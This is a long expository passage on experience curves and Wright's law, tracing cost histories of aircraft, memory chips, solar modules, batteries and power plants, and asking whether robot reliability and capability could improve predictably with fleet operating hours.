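# Experience curves and Wright's law as a precedent for robots that improve through deployment

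## What an experience curve is and what it would mean for robots

An experience curve relates the cost of making one more unit of a product to the total number of units already produced. For many products, the cost falls by roughly the same percentage each time that total doubles. Planners have long used these curves to forecast costs, first for aircraft and later for goods such as semiconductors and solar panels. A robot that learns from its own work might improve with hours of operation as regularly as airplanes get cheaper with units built. If so, one could roughly forecast how good robots will become from how much people use them.

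### Wright's airplanes

Theodore Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, an American aircraft maker, when he published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina's study of a wartime bomber factory, describes how Wright plotted the cost of an airplane, and the components of that cost, against the airplane's number in the production sequence. The cost fell steeply over the first few airplanes and more slowly after that. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the curves looked like straight lines.

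Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, describes the pattern as aircraft planners came to use it. The fourth airplane took only 80% as much direct labor as the second, the eighth 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. The tenth airplane took less than half the labor of the first. The commander of an air base in Ohio had reportedly noticed the pattern in 1925, so Wright, who was the first to publish it, was probably not the first to notice it.

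Wright had little data, even after years of collecting them. One of his two series covered fewer than 150 airplanes and the other fewer than 40. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe his conjecture as one about a given model of airplane in a given plant. Nearly everything that people now call Wright's law extends that conjecture to whole industries, to other kinds of cost or, in the case of robots, to things that are not costs.

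### The formula

Wright's law is the hypothesis that the experience curve is a power law:

C = C0 (N/N0)^(-b)

Here N is the cumulative number of units, C is the cost of a unit at that point, C0 is the cost at some earlier total N0, and b is a positive number, the experience exponent. Taking logarithms gives log C = log C0 − b log(N/N0), so the curve is a straight line with slope −b when both axes are logarithmic. Real data need not lie on a straight line. *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry* (Asher, 1956) examined whether they do. It was written for the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force.

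Doubling N multiplies the cost by 2^(-b), whether the doubling is from ten units to twenty or from one million to two million. The learning rate is the fraction by which the cost falls at each doubling, 1 − 2^(-b). Older texts usually quote the fraction that remains, so Hirschmann's "80% curve" has a learning rate of 20%.

A thousandfold rise in cumulative output is about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. At a 20% learning rate, each doubling leaves 80% of the cost, and 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.11. The product therefore ends up at about 11% of its original cost. Modest differences in the learning rate compound into very large ones:

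| Learning rate | Experience exponent b | Cost remaining after a thousandfold rise in cumulative output | Rise in cumulative output that cuts cost to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 35% | 3.8 million times |
| 20% | 0.32 | 11% | 1,300 times |
| 30% | 0.51 | 3% | 88 times |

In the formula, cost depends on cumulative output rather than time. A factory that has built 100 airplanes and builds 100 more each year takes one year to complete its next doubling, two years for the one after that, and four for the third. Costs keep falling at the same yearly rate only if annual output keeps growing.

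C can also stand for two different things. Arrow, and later economists who followed his reading of Wright, took it to be the labor that goes into the Nth airframe. Dos Reis, in *Manufacturing Progress Functions*, gives Wright's formula in terms of the average labor over all N units so far, and the US Government Accountability Office also uses Wright's name for that version. In an example with a 10% learning rate from GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, if the first 10 units cost $100 each on average, the first 20 will average $90 and the first 40 will average $81.

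The two versions have the same learning rate once N is more than a handful. If the average cost is A N^(-b), the total cost is A N^(1-b), and one more unit costs approximately the derivative of that, (1 − b) A N^(-b). The two lines are then parallel on logarithmic axes, but at a 20% learning rate the newest unit costs only about 68% of the running average. For a robot, the same gap would separate its failures per hour since launch from its failures per hour this month, so a forecaster who mistook the average since launch for the current rate would overstate the current machine's failures by almost half.

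### From labor hours to all costs

In a passage that Mishina quotes, Wright attributes the decline to workers becoming more proficient, less disruption from design changes, and machine setup time being spread over more airplanes. He adds that better tooling and standard procedures let less skilled people do the work. Mishina points out that these reasons match almost exactly those Adam Smith gave in 1776 for the benefits of dividing labor in a pin factory, where the benefits came from the scale of production and didn't require anyone to learn from accumulated output. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, similarly says that only one of Wright's explanations is unambiguously about an organization learning, and that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve.

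The economist Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into economic theory with his 1962 paper "The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing". Growth models of the period treated technological progress as dependent only on time. Arrow considered this "a confession of ignorance" and useless for policy, because governments can't control the passage of time. He proposed explaining progress by experience instead, since people can choose to acquire more of it. He cited Wright's finding that the labor for the Nth airframe is proportional to N^(-1/3), which corresponds to a learning rate of about 21%. He also cited the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per worker-hour rose by about 2% a year for 15 years without new investment.

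Arrow's paper contains a tension that matters for robots. Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that Arrow surveyed psychological theories of learning and concluded that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. Wright's result seems to suggest the opposite, that building more of the same thing is enough to learn.

The Boston Consulting Group, a business strategy firm, then widened the claim from labor to costs of every kind. Henderson, the firm's founder, dates the name "experience curve" to 1966 in his own account of the firm's history, *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*. The main evidence came from semiconductors, where the firm compared industry prices with the industry's accumulated volume. Some prices fell steadily, by about 25% after inflation with each doubling of volume, while others stayed flat for long periods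 and then fell steeply. Henderson distinguished the experience curve from the older learning curve, which covered only direct labor, and put the learning curve's reduction at 10 to 15% per doubling (lower than Hirschmann's 20%).

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) concluded that the company with the largest market share gains experience fastest and so keeps a self-sustaining cost advantage. BCG has since said that in industries where products change quickly, moving down one curve is no longer enough, and a company also has to be good at jumping to the next.

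Henderson claimed much more than the evidence supported. He conceded that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism, yet he considered the effect so universal that "its absence is almost a warning of mismanagement or misunderstanding". This claim is hard to refute because any exception can be blamed on the company. Thompson accepts that the fall in unit cost as cumulative output rises is among the best-documented regularities in economics, but argues that there is too little direct evidence for attributing it to organizational learning or for the strategies that follow from that interpretation.

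### What would have to improve, and with what

Applying the experience curve to robots requires three terms. A robot policy is the learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings and instructions into movements. A fleet is the set of robots that one operator runs, often with copies of the same policy. An operating domain is the range of places, conditions and tasks in which the operator allows the robots to work, such as a single warehouse or the streets of one city in dry weather.

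The historical law relates cost per unit to the cumulative number of units made. The proposed version for robots plots either failures (per attempt or per hour) or the number of tasks mastered against robot-hours. For failures, the formula has the same form, F = F0 (H/H0)^(-b), where F is the failure rate and H is the fleet's cumulative hours. The exponent b may differ from the one for airplanes, and the line may not be straight on log-log axes.

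In the historical cases, people did the learning. Mishina distinguishes two interpretations of cumulative output in the literature, as a measure of how much practice production workers have had or of how much feedback from the shop floor has reached the engineers who refine the product and the process. Hirschmann thought the human share of the work determined the learning rate, because "the fewer the people, the less the capacity for learning." He reported learning rates of about 20% where assembly by hand made up three-quarters of the labor, 15% where it made up half, and 10% where it made up one-quarter.

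One of Hirschmann's examples is close to the robot case because it relates a machine's performance to how much the machine has been used. He plotted the time an oil refinery's cracking unit took to process 100,000 barrels against the total amount of oil it had processed so far. The time fell by about 10% each time that total doubled. The improvement came from the operators rather than from any learning by the equipment. They discovered how much safety margin the designers had left, and removed bottlenecks one at a time until the remaining ones were expensive to fix.

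Hirschmann's premise does not hold for a robot with a learned policy, since experience can in principle change the machine's own behavior, and one robot's lesson can reach every other robot as a software update. This is a reason to think robots could learn faster than refineries did. But for a policy to improve, someone has to record what happened during operation, find the useful parts, retrain the policy and check that the new version is not worse. This process is much more like feedback to engineers than a worker's practice, and a fleet whose operator neglects it could work for millions of hours without improving.

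### Cheaper, more reliable, more capable

Someone who invokes Wright's law for robots may mean that robots get cheaper as factories build more of them, that they get more reliable as they work more, or that they become able to do more kinds of work. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one is at best weak evidence for the others.

The claim about cost applies Wright's law in its original form to another manufactured product. The robot does not need to learn anything, because an arm that repeats one fixed motion could still get cheaper as its makers build more arms. Experience here means the number of units built, and the relevant precedents are other goods made of motors, batteries and electronics.

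Reliability means how rarely a machine fails at a task within its range. A useful gain in reliability can take much more experience than a useful cut in cost, because a product that becomes ten times cheaper has usually transformed its market, while a robot may need to fail hundreds of times less often before anyone will leave it unattended. Suppose a robot fails at one attempt in 100 and its customers will tolerate one failure in 10,000. At a 20% learning rate, this hundredfold improvement requires cumulative experience to grow by a factor of about 1.6 million. At 30% the factor is about 7,700, and at 50%, where b equals 1, it is 100.

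The starting point matters as much as the learning rate. With a 20% learning rate, a fleet of a million robots that each work 5,000 hours a year would reach the target in a little over three years if the robots had reached the one-in-100 level after 10,000 hours of total experience. If reaching that level had taken a million hours, the fleet would need more than 300 years.

Capability is the range of tasks and conditions a machine can handle at all, and it is the hardest of the three to graph because it has no natural unit. Folding towels and folding shirts could count as one task or two, and the slope of the curve would depend on the choice. It is also unclear whether more hours of the same work would increase capability. A robot that has stacked boxes for 10,000 hours has no experience of stairs, and if Arrow was right that learning comes from new problems, the variety of the work may matter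 more than its duration.

Capability and reliability are also hard to separate in the data. An operator that starts using its robots in harder places too will probably see more failures per hour, even if the policy is improving everywhere, and one that retreats to easy places will probably see fewer. Aircraft factories had a similar problem. Hirschmann describes how labor hours jumped when a plant modified a model and then fell quickly back toward the old slope, whereas a wholly new model sent them back to about where the previous one had begun. A large part of the case for robot experience curves depends on how much of what it has learned a robot policy keeps when its tasks or hardware change, which is an empirical question.

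If all three claims hold, they reinforce one another. Cheaper robots lead to larger fleets, larger fleets accumulate operating hours faster, those hours make the robots better, and better robots sell in greater numbers, which makes them cheaper again. The operator with the largest fleet would then have the kind of advantage Henderson attributed to market share. But a failure at any step would weaken the whole loop. For example, robots that get cheaper without becoming reliable enough to work unattended might never sell in the numbers the rest of the argument assumes.

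Experience curves bear on how fast AI could gain physical abilities. A system that writes software or proves theorems can make many attempts on a computer, where a failure does little harm. A robot has to wait for each physical action to finish, and its attempts wear out or break real objects. If reliability and capability depend mainly on robot-hours, the number of robots at work limits the pace of progress. Progress would be slow while fleets are small and speed up as they grow, and outsiders could predict much of it by counting the robots in use.

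If robots instead improve mainly through better algorithms, simulation, or data that no robot collected, they could improve quickly with few machines in the field, and robot-hours would not predict their progress well. Economists have considered a similar alternative for factories, in which improvement follows elapsed time instead of output. Mishina suggests calling it "learning by thinking". AI that accelerates research would speed up this kind of learning without adding robot-hours.

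## Cost histories of aircraft, semiconductors, solar panels and batteries

Confidence in Wright's law comes mostly from a few products with long price or labor records. For the four below, cost fell by at least 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. But analysts chose to measure different things, which explains much of the gap between a 20% and a 40% learning rate.

| Product | Measure | Period | Change | Doublings of cumulative output | Learning rate |
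|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airframes | Labor per airframe | Up to 1936 | Fell to about a fifth | About 7 | 20% |
| Memory chips | Price per megabyte | 1973–2007 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars to a few cents | More than 30 | About 40% |
| Solar modules | Price per watt | 1976–2025 | About $100 to $0.09 | More than 20 | 26% |
| Lithium-ion cells | Price per kilowatt-hour | 1992–2016 | Fell by about 97% | About 15 | 20% |

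### Aircraft

Wright's longer series spans about seven doublings. At a 20% learning rate, the last airplane in it would have needed about a fifth as much labor as the first.

That rate applied to labor alone. Wright found that the cost of raw materials fell by only about 5% per doubling, as *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) points out, though materials may already have been close to their minimum cost. The difference matters for anything assembled from purchased parts. Suppose labor and materials each make up half the cost of the first airplane. After seven doublings, the cost of labor has fallen to 21% of its starting level and the cost of materials to 70%, so an airplane costs 45% as much as the first one. The average learning rate for the whole airplane is just under 11%. The rate falls with each doubling because materials make up a growing share of the cost,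 which by this point is more than three-quarters.

American factories built more than 250,000 planes during the Second World War, according to *Engines of Power* (2021). That total covers many different models, so it doesn't belong on a single experience curve, but prices of individual models fell. The US Army Air Forces' *Statistical Digest* lists the average price of a B-17 bomber as about $301,000 in 1939–41 and about $188,000 in 1945, a drop of 38% before allowing for inflation.

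The economist Armen Alchian, who fitted curves to wartime airframes for RAND, found that the slopes also differed between models and factories. Using a curve to predict the total labor for a production run gave an average error of about 25%.

### Memory chips and transistors

BCG derived its 25% learning rate from semiconductors in the 1960s. Later estimates for memory chips range from about 20 to 40%, mostly because they use different units.

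The higher estimates use the price of a given amount of memory. In the computer scientist John McCallum's compilation of advertised prices, a megabyte cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in 1973 and a few cents in 2007, a fall by a factor of roughly ten million. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues fitted experience curves to long series like this one in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) and found learning rates of roughly 40% for memory chips and 45% for transistors. The rate for hard disk drives was 47%, because their price fell by about 45% a year while cumulative output grew by more than 80% a year.

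Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured output in chips rather than megabytes. They studied seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992 and found an average learning rate of 20% within a generation, about the same as for aircraft labor.

Both figures can be right, because the higher learning rate includes product redesign, which the lower one mostly leaves out. A new generation of memory chip typically stored four times as much as the last. If it eventually sold for the same price per chip, the price per megabyte fell by 75% even if factories had become no better at making chips.

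Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation did little to lower the cost of the next, much like the restart that Hirschmann described for new aircraft models. Robot makers that replace their hardware every couple of years could likewise lose much of the benefit of their earlier experience.

### Solar modules

Solar modules, the finished panels that makers sell, have the longest record of the four in years. In 1976 a module cost roughly $100 per watt in today's money, and the industry had shipped less than one megawatt in total. By the end of 2025 it had shipped 3,178 gigawatts, and the price was about $0.09 per watt. The 2025 figures come from ITRPV (2026), the industry's annual technology roadmap, which puts the learning rate for the whole period at 26%, up from 24.9% two editions earlier.

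The data follow a fairly straight line on logarithmic axes through 2003, when cumulative shipments reached 3.1 gigawatts. Cumulative shipments have since doubled ten more times, and prices have swung much further from the line. Prices stalled in the mid-2000s, when refined silicon was scarce, and collapsed once new factories opened. A fit that starts in 2006 therefore starts with unusually high prices, and it gives a learning rate of 40.8%.

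At 26%, cutting the price to a tenth takes about 200 times as much cumulative output, while at 40.8% it takes about 21 times as much. The longer record is the safer guide, because the recent one starts in a shortage and ends in a glut. At the end of 2025, factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year, roughly twice the 706 gigawatts they shipped. Several of the largest makers were losing money, so prices had recently fallen by more than costs.

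ITRPV also splits the decline since 2010 into two parts. Higher efficiency, which gets more watts out of each module, contributes about 8% per doubling, and a lower price per module contributes about 10.5%. Together these come to less than 18%, so they don't fully account for the steep recent curve. A fitted line also can't establish what caused the decline.

Solar module prices have recently stopped falling. They rose by about a cent per watt during 2025, mainly because China stopped adding excess capacity. *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026) gives a benchmark price of $0.109 per watt for Chinese export modules in late July 2026. Shanghai Metals Market's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026) reports that by the end of September, export prices were above their August lows but below their early July level. The benchmark differs from the roadmap's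 average, so comparing them doesn't give an exact rate of increase, but neither source indicates a new low.

One or two such years are weak evidence of the long-run slope. Shipments barely grew in 2025, and at that pace cumulative shipments would take four and a half years to double. Even if the price kept falling 26% with each doubling, it would fall only about 6 or 7% a year, and a change in trade policy or a shortage could easily hide a decline that small.

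### Lithium-ion batteries

*Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) is the main historical study of battery prices. To find out why earlier estimates of the learning rate ranged from 14 to 30%, Ziegler and Trancik collected 25 series of cell prices or costs and 27 series of market size, traced them to their original sources where they could, and combined the most reliable into representative series.

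"Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline" (Ziegler and Trancik, 2021) reports that the price per kilowatt-hour of storage had fallen by about 97% since lithium-ion cells went on sale in 1991. For 1992 to 2016, the learning rate was 20.4% for all cells and 24.0% for cylindrical cells, the oldest shape and on average the cheapest. Both prices fell by about 13% a year, but the cylindrical learning rate was higher because that market grew more slowly and its cumulative size doubled fewer times.

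The estimated learning rate also depends on how experience is measured. Ziegler and Trancik got 24.0% when they compared the price of cylindrical cells with the number of cylindrical cells made, 21.7% when they used the number of cells of every shape, and 20.1% when they used the total energy capacity of all cells. Cutting the price to a tenth takes about 340 times as much output at 24.0% and about 1,200 times as much at 20.1%.

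Price per kilowatt-hour also doesn't reflect how much more energy cells came to hold per liter, which matters in a phone or a car. When Ziegler and Trancik counted energy density as part of the service a cell provides, the learning rate rose from 20% to 27% for all cells and from 24% to 31% for cylindrical ones. The lower rates are suited to estimating the cost of storing energy, and the higher ones to estimating the cost of storing it in a small space. Someone estimating a learning rate for robots has a similar choice between the price of a robot and the price of the work it can do.

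Finally, the estimate depends on the years included. Ziegler and Trancik calculated a learning rate for every interval of seven years or more between 1991 and 2016. The rates varied widely across the shorter intervals and less across the longer ones, even though all of them came from the same two data series. This suggests that a curve fitted to only a few years of robot data would be unreliable.

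The recent price data are for packs, which combine many cells with wiring, cooling and controls. McKerracher, of the research firm BloombergNEF, puts the average pack price at $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025. The 2025 price was a record low, even though battery metals had become more expensive. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the fall to excess factory capacity, intense competition and a shift to cheaper iron-based cells, and predicts another decline in 2026.

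The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack rose by 5% to $117 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, the second increase since BloombergNEF's survey began in 2010, after one in 2022. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 figure as $111, probably because BloombergNEF restates earlier years in current dollars. After adjusting for inflation, packs were still 92% cheaper than in 2010.

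Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that tariffs and a move to local production raised the average price in North America by 16% to $145, while the European average fell by 4%. Demand for grid storage pushed up the price of storage packs by 23%, but packs for electric vehicles rose by only 2%. These causes of the rise had little to do with how well factories made batteries. The average in China was $88. At a 20% learning rate, it would take more than two doublings of cumulative output to bring the North American price down to that level, so a buyer's location can affect the price as much as years of industry experience.

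### Nuclear reactors and coal plants

Nuclear power is the best-known case of costs rising with experience. France built 58 reactors of a few standard designs for a single state utility, conditions that should have favored learning. But Grubler (2010) estimated in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* that the real construction cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first reactors and the last. France's Court of Audit later published accounts that show a smaller increase, from about €1,070 per kilowatt at Fessenheim, one of the earliest plants, to about €2,060 at Chooz, one of the last. Since 58 reactors are just under six doublings, even the smaller increase implies a learning rate of about −12%.

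Costs in the United States also rose steeply from the late 1960s, as regulators added safety requirements and projects took longer. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that South Korea's costs fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008, while it kept building similar reactors at a steady pace. Nuclear costs can therefore fall as builders gain experience, but experience alone did not guarantee lower costs.

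Coal power learned quickly for decades and then stopped. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed American costs from 1882 to 2006 by building up the cost of a kilowatt-hour from its parts:

cost = operation and maintenance + (coal price + transport) / (energy content of coal × plant efficiency) + yearly capital charge / yearly output

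The total cost of generating electricity from coal fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970, from about 30 cents to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2006 money. More than half of the drop came from greater efficiency. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, while the average plant reached 32 to 34% around 1960 and then stayed there. Another quarter came from running plants for more of the year. Cheaper construction contributed only 12%, although the cost of building a kilowatt of capacity fell by about 80% between 1908 and 1970.

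After 1970 the total rose by more than half. Construction costs per kilowatt doubled by the late 1980s, partly because new laws required pollution controls. Sulfur scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%, so they explain only a small part of the doubling. Construction also took longer and plants got smaller, but economists have not fully explained the increase.

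Even without it, the decline could not have continued for long. Fuel usually made up 50 to 65% of the cost, and the price of coal has fluctuated for more than a century with no long-term trend. Once plants stopped becoming more efficient, the price of electricity could not fall below the cost of the fuel. The steam cycle in a typical modern plant has a theoretical efficiency limit of around 46%, so even a plant with no other losses would burn only about 30% less coal than the average one. An experience curve fitted to data from 1902 to 1970 would not have shown this limit, because the fuel cost per unit of electricity, which would later dominate, was still falling.

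### Why small standard units learn faster

A large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt. Matching that takes about 1.4 million of the most powerful solar modules now on sale, which are rated at 730 watts each. By the time a solar industry has built its first gigawatt, it has doubled the total number of units it has made 20 times, whereas the reactor builder has finished one unit. A module factory can also find out within days whether a design change worked, which may take the reactor builder years.

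*Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) found that energy technologies with smaller units tended to have higher learning rates. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) put more weight on complexity and on how much each project must be adapted to its site and local rules. These explanations overlap because a factory making small units can repeat the same steps under the same conditions, while the builder of a large plant often has a new site, a new workforce and a revised design. If the rules change during construction, the builder may also have to redo finished work.

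Coal plants are large, yet their construction costs fell for 60 years, so size alone doesn't determine whether a technology's costs fall. The famous precedents also reflect a selection effect, because solar modules and batteries became well known by getting cheap enough to sell in enormous numbers, while products whose costs stayed high seldom have long records.

Robots resemble solar modules more than nuclear reactors because they are small, factories can make identical copies, and they use motors, batteries and chips that other industries also buy. Installing them, however, can be more like a construction project. A traditional industrial arm needs grippers, safety fencing and programming for its particular job, and integrators commonly estimate that the arm is only about a third of the installed cost. General-purpose robots might avoid much of the other costs, but only if they can adapt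 to a workplace without an engineer redesigning it.

### The price of robot hardware

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) reports that prices of industrial robot arms in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, and by about 80% after adjusting for improvements in quality. Adjusting for quality makes a large difference for batteries too.

ARK Invest, an investment firm that promotes robotics and other new technologies, estimated the average price of an industrial robot at about $69,000 in 2005 and $27,000 in 2017, and inferred a learning rate of about 50%. This is weak evidence for such a steep curve, because cumulative production only about doubled in those years and the average price can fall when buyers switch to smaller arms.

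Humanoid robots have an even shorter history. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that the cost of making one had fallen by about 40% in a year, from a range of $50,000–$250,000 to $30,000–$150,000. The Chinese maker Unitree launched its H1 humanoid in 2023 at around $90,000, the G1 in 2024 at $16,000 and the R1 in 2025 at $5,900. These prices don't form an experience curve, because the machines differ. The H1 is as tall as an adult, while the R1 stands about 1.2 meters tall and weighs about 25 kilograms. The prices also don't indicate whether the maker is earning a profit or whether the robots can do useful work.

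All of these figures are for hardware, which is only part of the cost of a robot's labor. Suppose a humanoid costs $30,000 and works 12,000 hours before it wears out, so the hardware costs $2.50 an hour. If one person paid $20 an hour supervises four robots, supervision adds $5. Halving the price of the robot cuts the total from $7.50 to $6.25, or by 17%. Keeping the same hardware but making the robot reliable enough for one person to supervise 40 cuts the total from $7.50 to $3, or by 60%.

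## Learning rates and forecast errors across many technologies

Airplanes, chips, solar modules and batteries are a selective sample, so they may not be typical of ordinary products. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and later at the University of Oxford pooled records for dozens of products. The pooled data show how widely learning rates vary and how large the errors tend to be when a forecast is based on a learning rate.

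### Six laws and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for predicting cost, using yearly costs and output for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. The main rival to Wright's law was a generalised form of Moore's law, which holds that a product's cost falls by the same percentage every year, however much of it the industry makes. Others came from Goddard, who thought that only the current scale of production mattered; Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen; and the economist William Nordhaus.

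Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what followed. They picked a year, fitted each formula to the earlier data, predicted the cost in every later year, and measured the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs. They repeated this for each possible starting year, which produced 37,745 errors to analyze.

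| Law | Predicts cost from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall, by a small margin |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore (generalised) | Calendar year | Slightly worse than Wright at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worst at long horizons |
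| Nordhaus | Calendar year and cumulative production | Dropped because of large, erratic errors |

Nordhaus's formula contains both Wright's law and Moore's law, so it fits past data at least as well as either. But it forecast badly because of overfitting: its extra flexibility let it fit chance patterns in the data that didn't recur. Nordhaus had warned that such data can hardly separate the effect of experience from that of time. Overfitting is still common, and *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the reasons that energy forecasts reach unreliable conclusions.

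The five remaining laws performed similarly. Their pooled errors imply that a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. The differences between technologies were roughly ten times as large as the differences between laws, so the choice of product matters much more than the choice of formula. Goddard's law did nearly as well, which suggests that much of what looks like learning from experience comes from making more units per year.

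### How widely learning rates vary

The table in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* lists exponents for 51 products, most of them from the same database. These are some of them, converted to learning rates:

| Product | Yearly growth in cumulative experience | Experience exponent b | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines | 43% | 0.07 | 5% |
| Primary aluminum | 10% | 0.21 | 13% |
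| Solar modules | 37% | 0.38 | 23% |
| Acrylonitrile | 14% | 0.61 | 34% |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 89% | 0.68 | 38% |
| Transistors | 79% | 0.85 | 45% |
| Titanium dioxide | 3% | 1.19 | 56% |
| Milk | 0.7% | 2.59 | 83% |

The median learning rate is 34%, for acrylonitrile, an ingredient of plastics and synthetic fibers. Just over half of the products fall between 23% (solar modules) and 45% (transistors). Wright's 20% for airframes looks low by comparison, but there are good reasons to think that 34% is too high for a typical product.

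The most important reason is how the researchers estimated experience from before the data begin. They assumed that output had always grown at g, its average rate over the recorded period, so past production equals the first year's output divided by g. This avoids treating an old industry as if it had started from nothing in the first year on record. An industry whose output grows by 50% a year starts with experience equal to twice its first year's output. Milk output grew by about 0.8% a year, so milk starts with about 125 times its first year's output.

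With that much prior experience, the cumulative total grew by only about 70% over the 78 years of milk data. Meanwhile the performance measure that stands in for the cost of milk improved by about 2% a year. The method credits all of that improvement to less than one doubling, hence a learning rate of 83%. If one starts from zero instead, the total doubles almost seven times and the same record gives a learning rate of about 20%. People had been producing milk for thousands of years, so the correction is reasonable in itself. The trouble is that when experience barely grows, anything else that makes a product better over time ends up inflating the exponent. (The one exponent above milk's is for an automotive series that also measures performance, against distance driven.)

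This effect appears across the whole table. The median learning rate is 56% for the 11 products whose cumulative experience grew by about 6% a year or less, and 23% for the 13 whose experience grew by more than 20% a year. The fast-growing products are the better comparison for robots, whose cumulative hours should grow quickly for years, but the learning rates of these products still range from 5% to 47%.

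The sample also favors products that improved, because the researchers took their data from published experience curves, and people seldom publish one for a product that didn't improve. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, gasoline, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. That was reasonable for a study of how improving technologies behave, but it means the list of 51 also leaves them out. Putting all 13 back at the bottom of the list would lower the median learning rate from 34% to 27%. In Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors*, Nordhaus objects that the data also leave out products that failed in the market, which makes such laws a poor guide to very young technologies.

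Forty of the 51 products are chemicals or metals, many of them from a book that BCG published in 1972. They don't raise the median by themselves, since the median learning rate of the other 11 products is 38%, the rate for memory chips. But mid-century petrochemicals are an odd sample for predicting anything else. Even for a single material, the estimate can depend on the data series. Low-density polyethylene, the plastic in shopping bags, appears twice in the table, with a learning rate of 24% in one series and 35% in the other.

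### Why Wright's law and Moore's law forecast about equally well

It may seem odd that a formula that ignores production does almost as well as one based on it. Nagy and colleagues explain this with an identity that they credit to Sahal, who published it in 1979. Suppose cumulative output N grows exponentially at rate g while cost C falls exponentially at rate m:

N = N0 e^(gt) and C = C0 e^(-mt)

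The first equation gives t = (1/g) log(N/N0). Substituting that into the second gives

C = C0 (N/N0)^(-m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m/g. The derivation does not depend on any assumption about learning. Any cost that falls at a steady yearly rate forms a straight line on logarithmic axes when plotted against any total that grows at a steady yearly rate.

The identity holds closely in real data. Solar module prices fell at a rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative output grew at 0.318, and the ratio of the two is 0.38, the same as the exponent fitted directly. The match is less close when growth is erratic, as with wind turbines, where the ratio is 0.11 and the fitted exponent is 0.07.

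Cumulative output usually grows steadily, because a good or bad year changes the running total only a little. If production grows by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, growth in the cumulative total has a standard deviation of only about 2 points. The logarithm of experience therefore rises at a nearly constant rate, g. If the logarithm of cost falls by m a year, Moore's law predicts a fall of mh over the next h years. Wright's law predicts a fall of b times the growth in log experience. Since b is m/g and log experience grows by gh, this is also mh.

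In hindcasts on the 51 products, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, even though the researchers supplied it with actual future output, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Alberth had earlier found the experience curve far better than a time trend, but the larger datasets don't support so big a gap.

For robots, a straight experience curve would therefore be weak evidence that operating hours cause improvement. If better chips and algorithms cut a robot's failure rate by 20% a year, and its fleet's cumulative hours happened to double every year, the data would fit a 20% learning rate exactly, even if nobody had looked at what the robots recorded. Testing whether experience is the cause requires cases in which output suddenly jumps or stalls.

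The two laws also give different forecasts when the growth rate changes. If the imaginary fleet's hours start to double every three years instead of every year, Wright's law predicts that failures will fall by only 7% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 20%. Such a slowdown is normal. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) assembles data on 120 mature technologies and models their growth as S-curves, which start slowly, speed up and then level off.

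Solar power will probably reach that point soon. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate that if solar and wind kept growing at their recent exponential rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 using Moore's law, or $12 to $15 using Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower growth. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, and they regard the choice between the two methods as an open question.

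### How wide a forecast should be

Most experience-curve forecasts are a single line, with no indication of how far off it might be. Farmer and Lafond derived the likely error. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shocks. A forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and extends it h years ahead. If K is the standard deviation of the shocks, the variance of the error in log cost is

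K² (h + h²/m)

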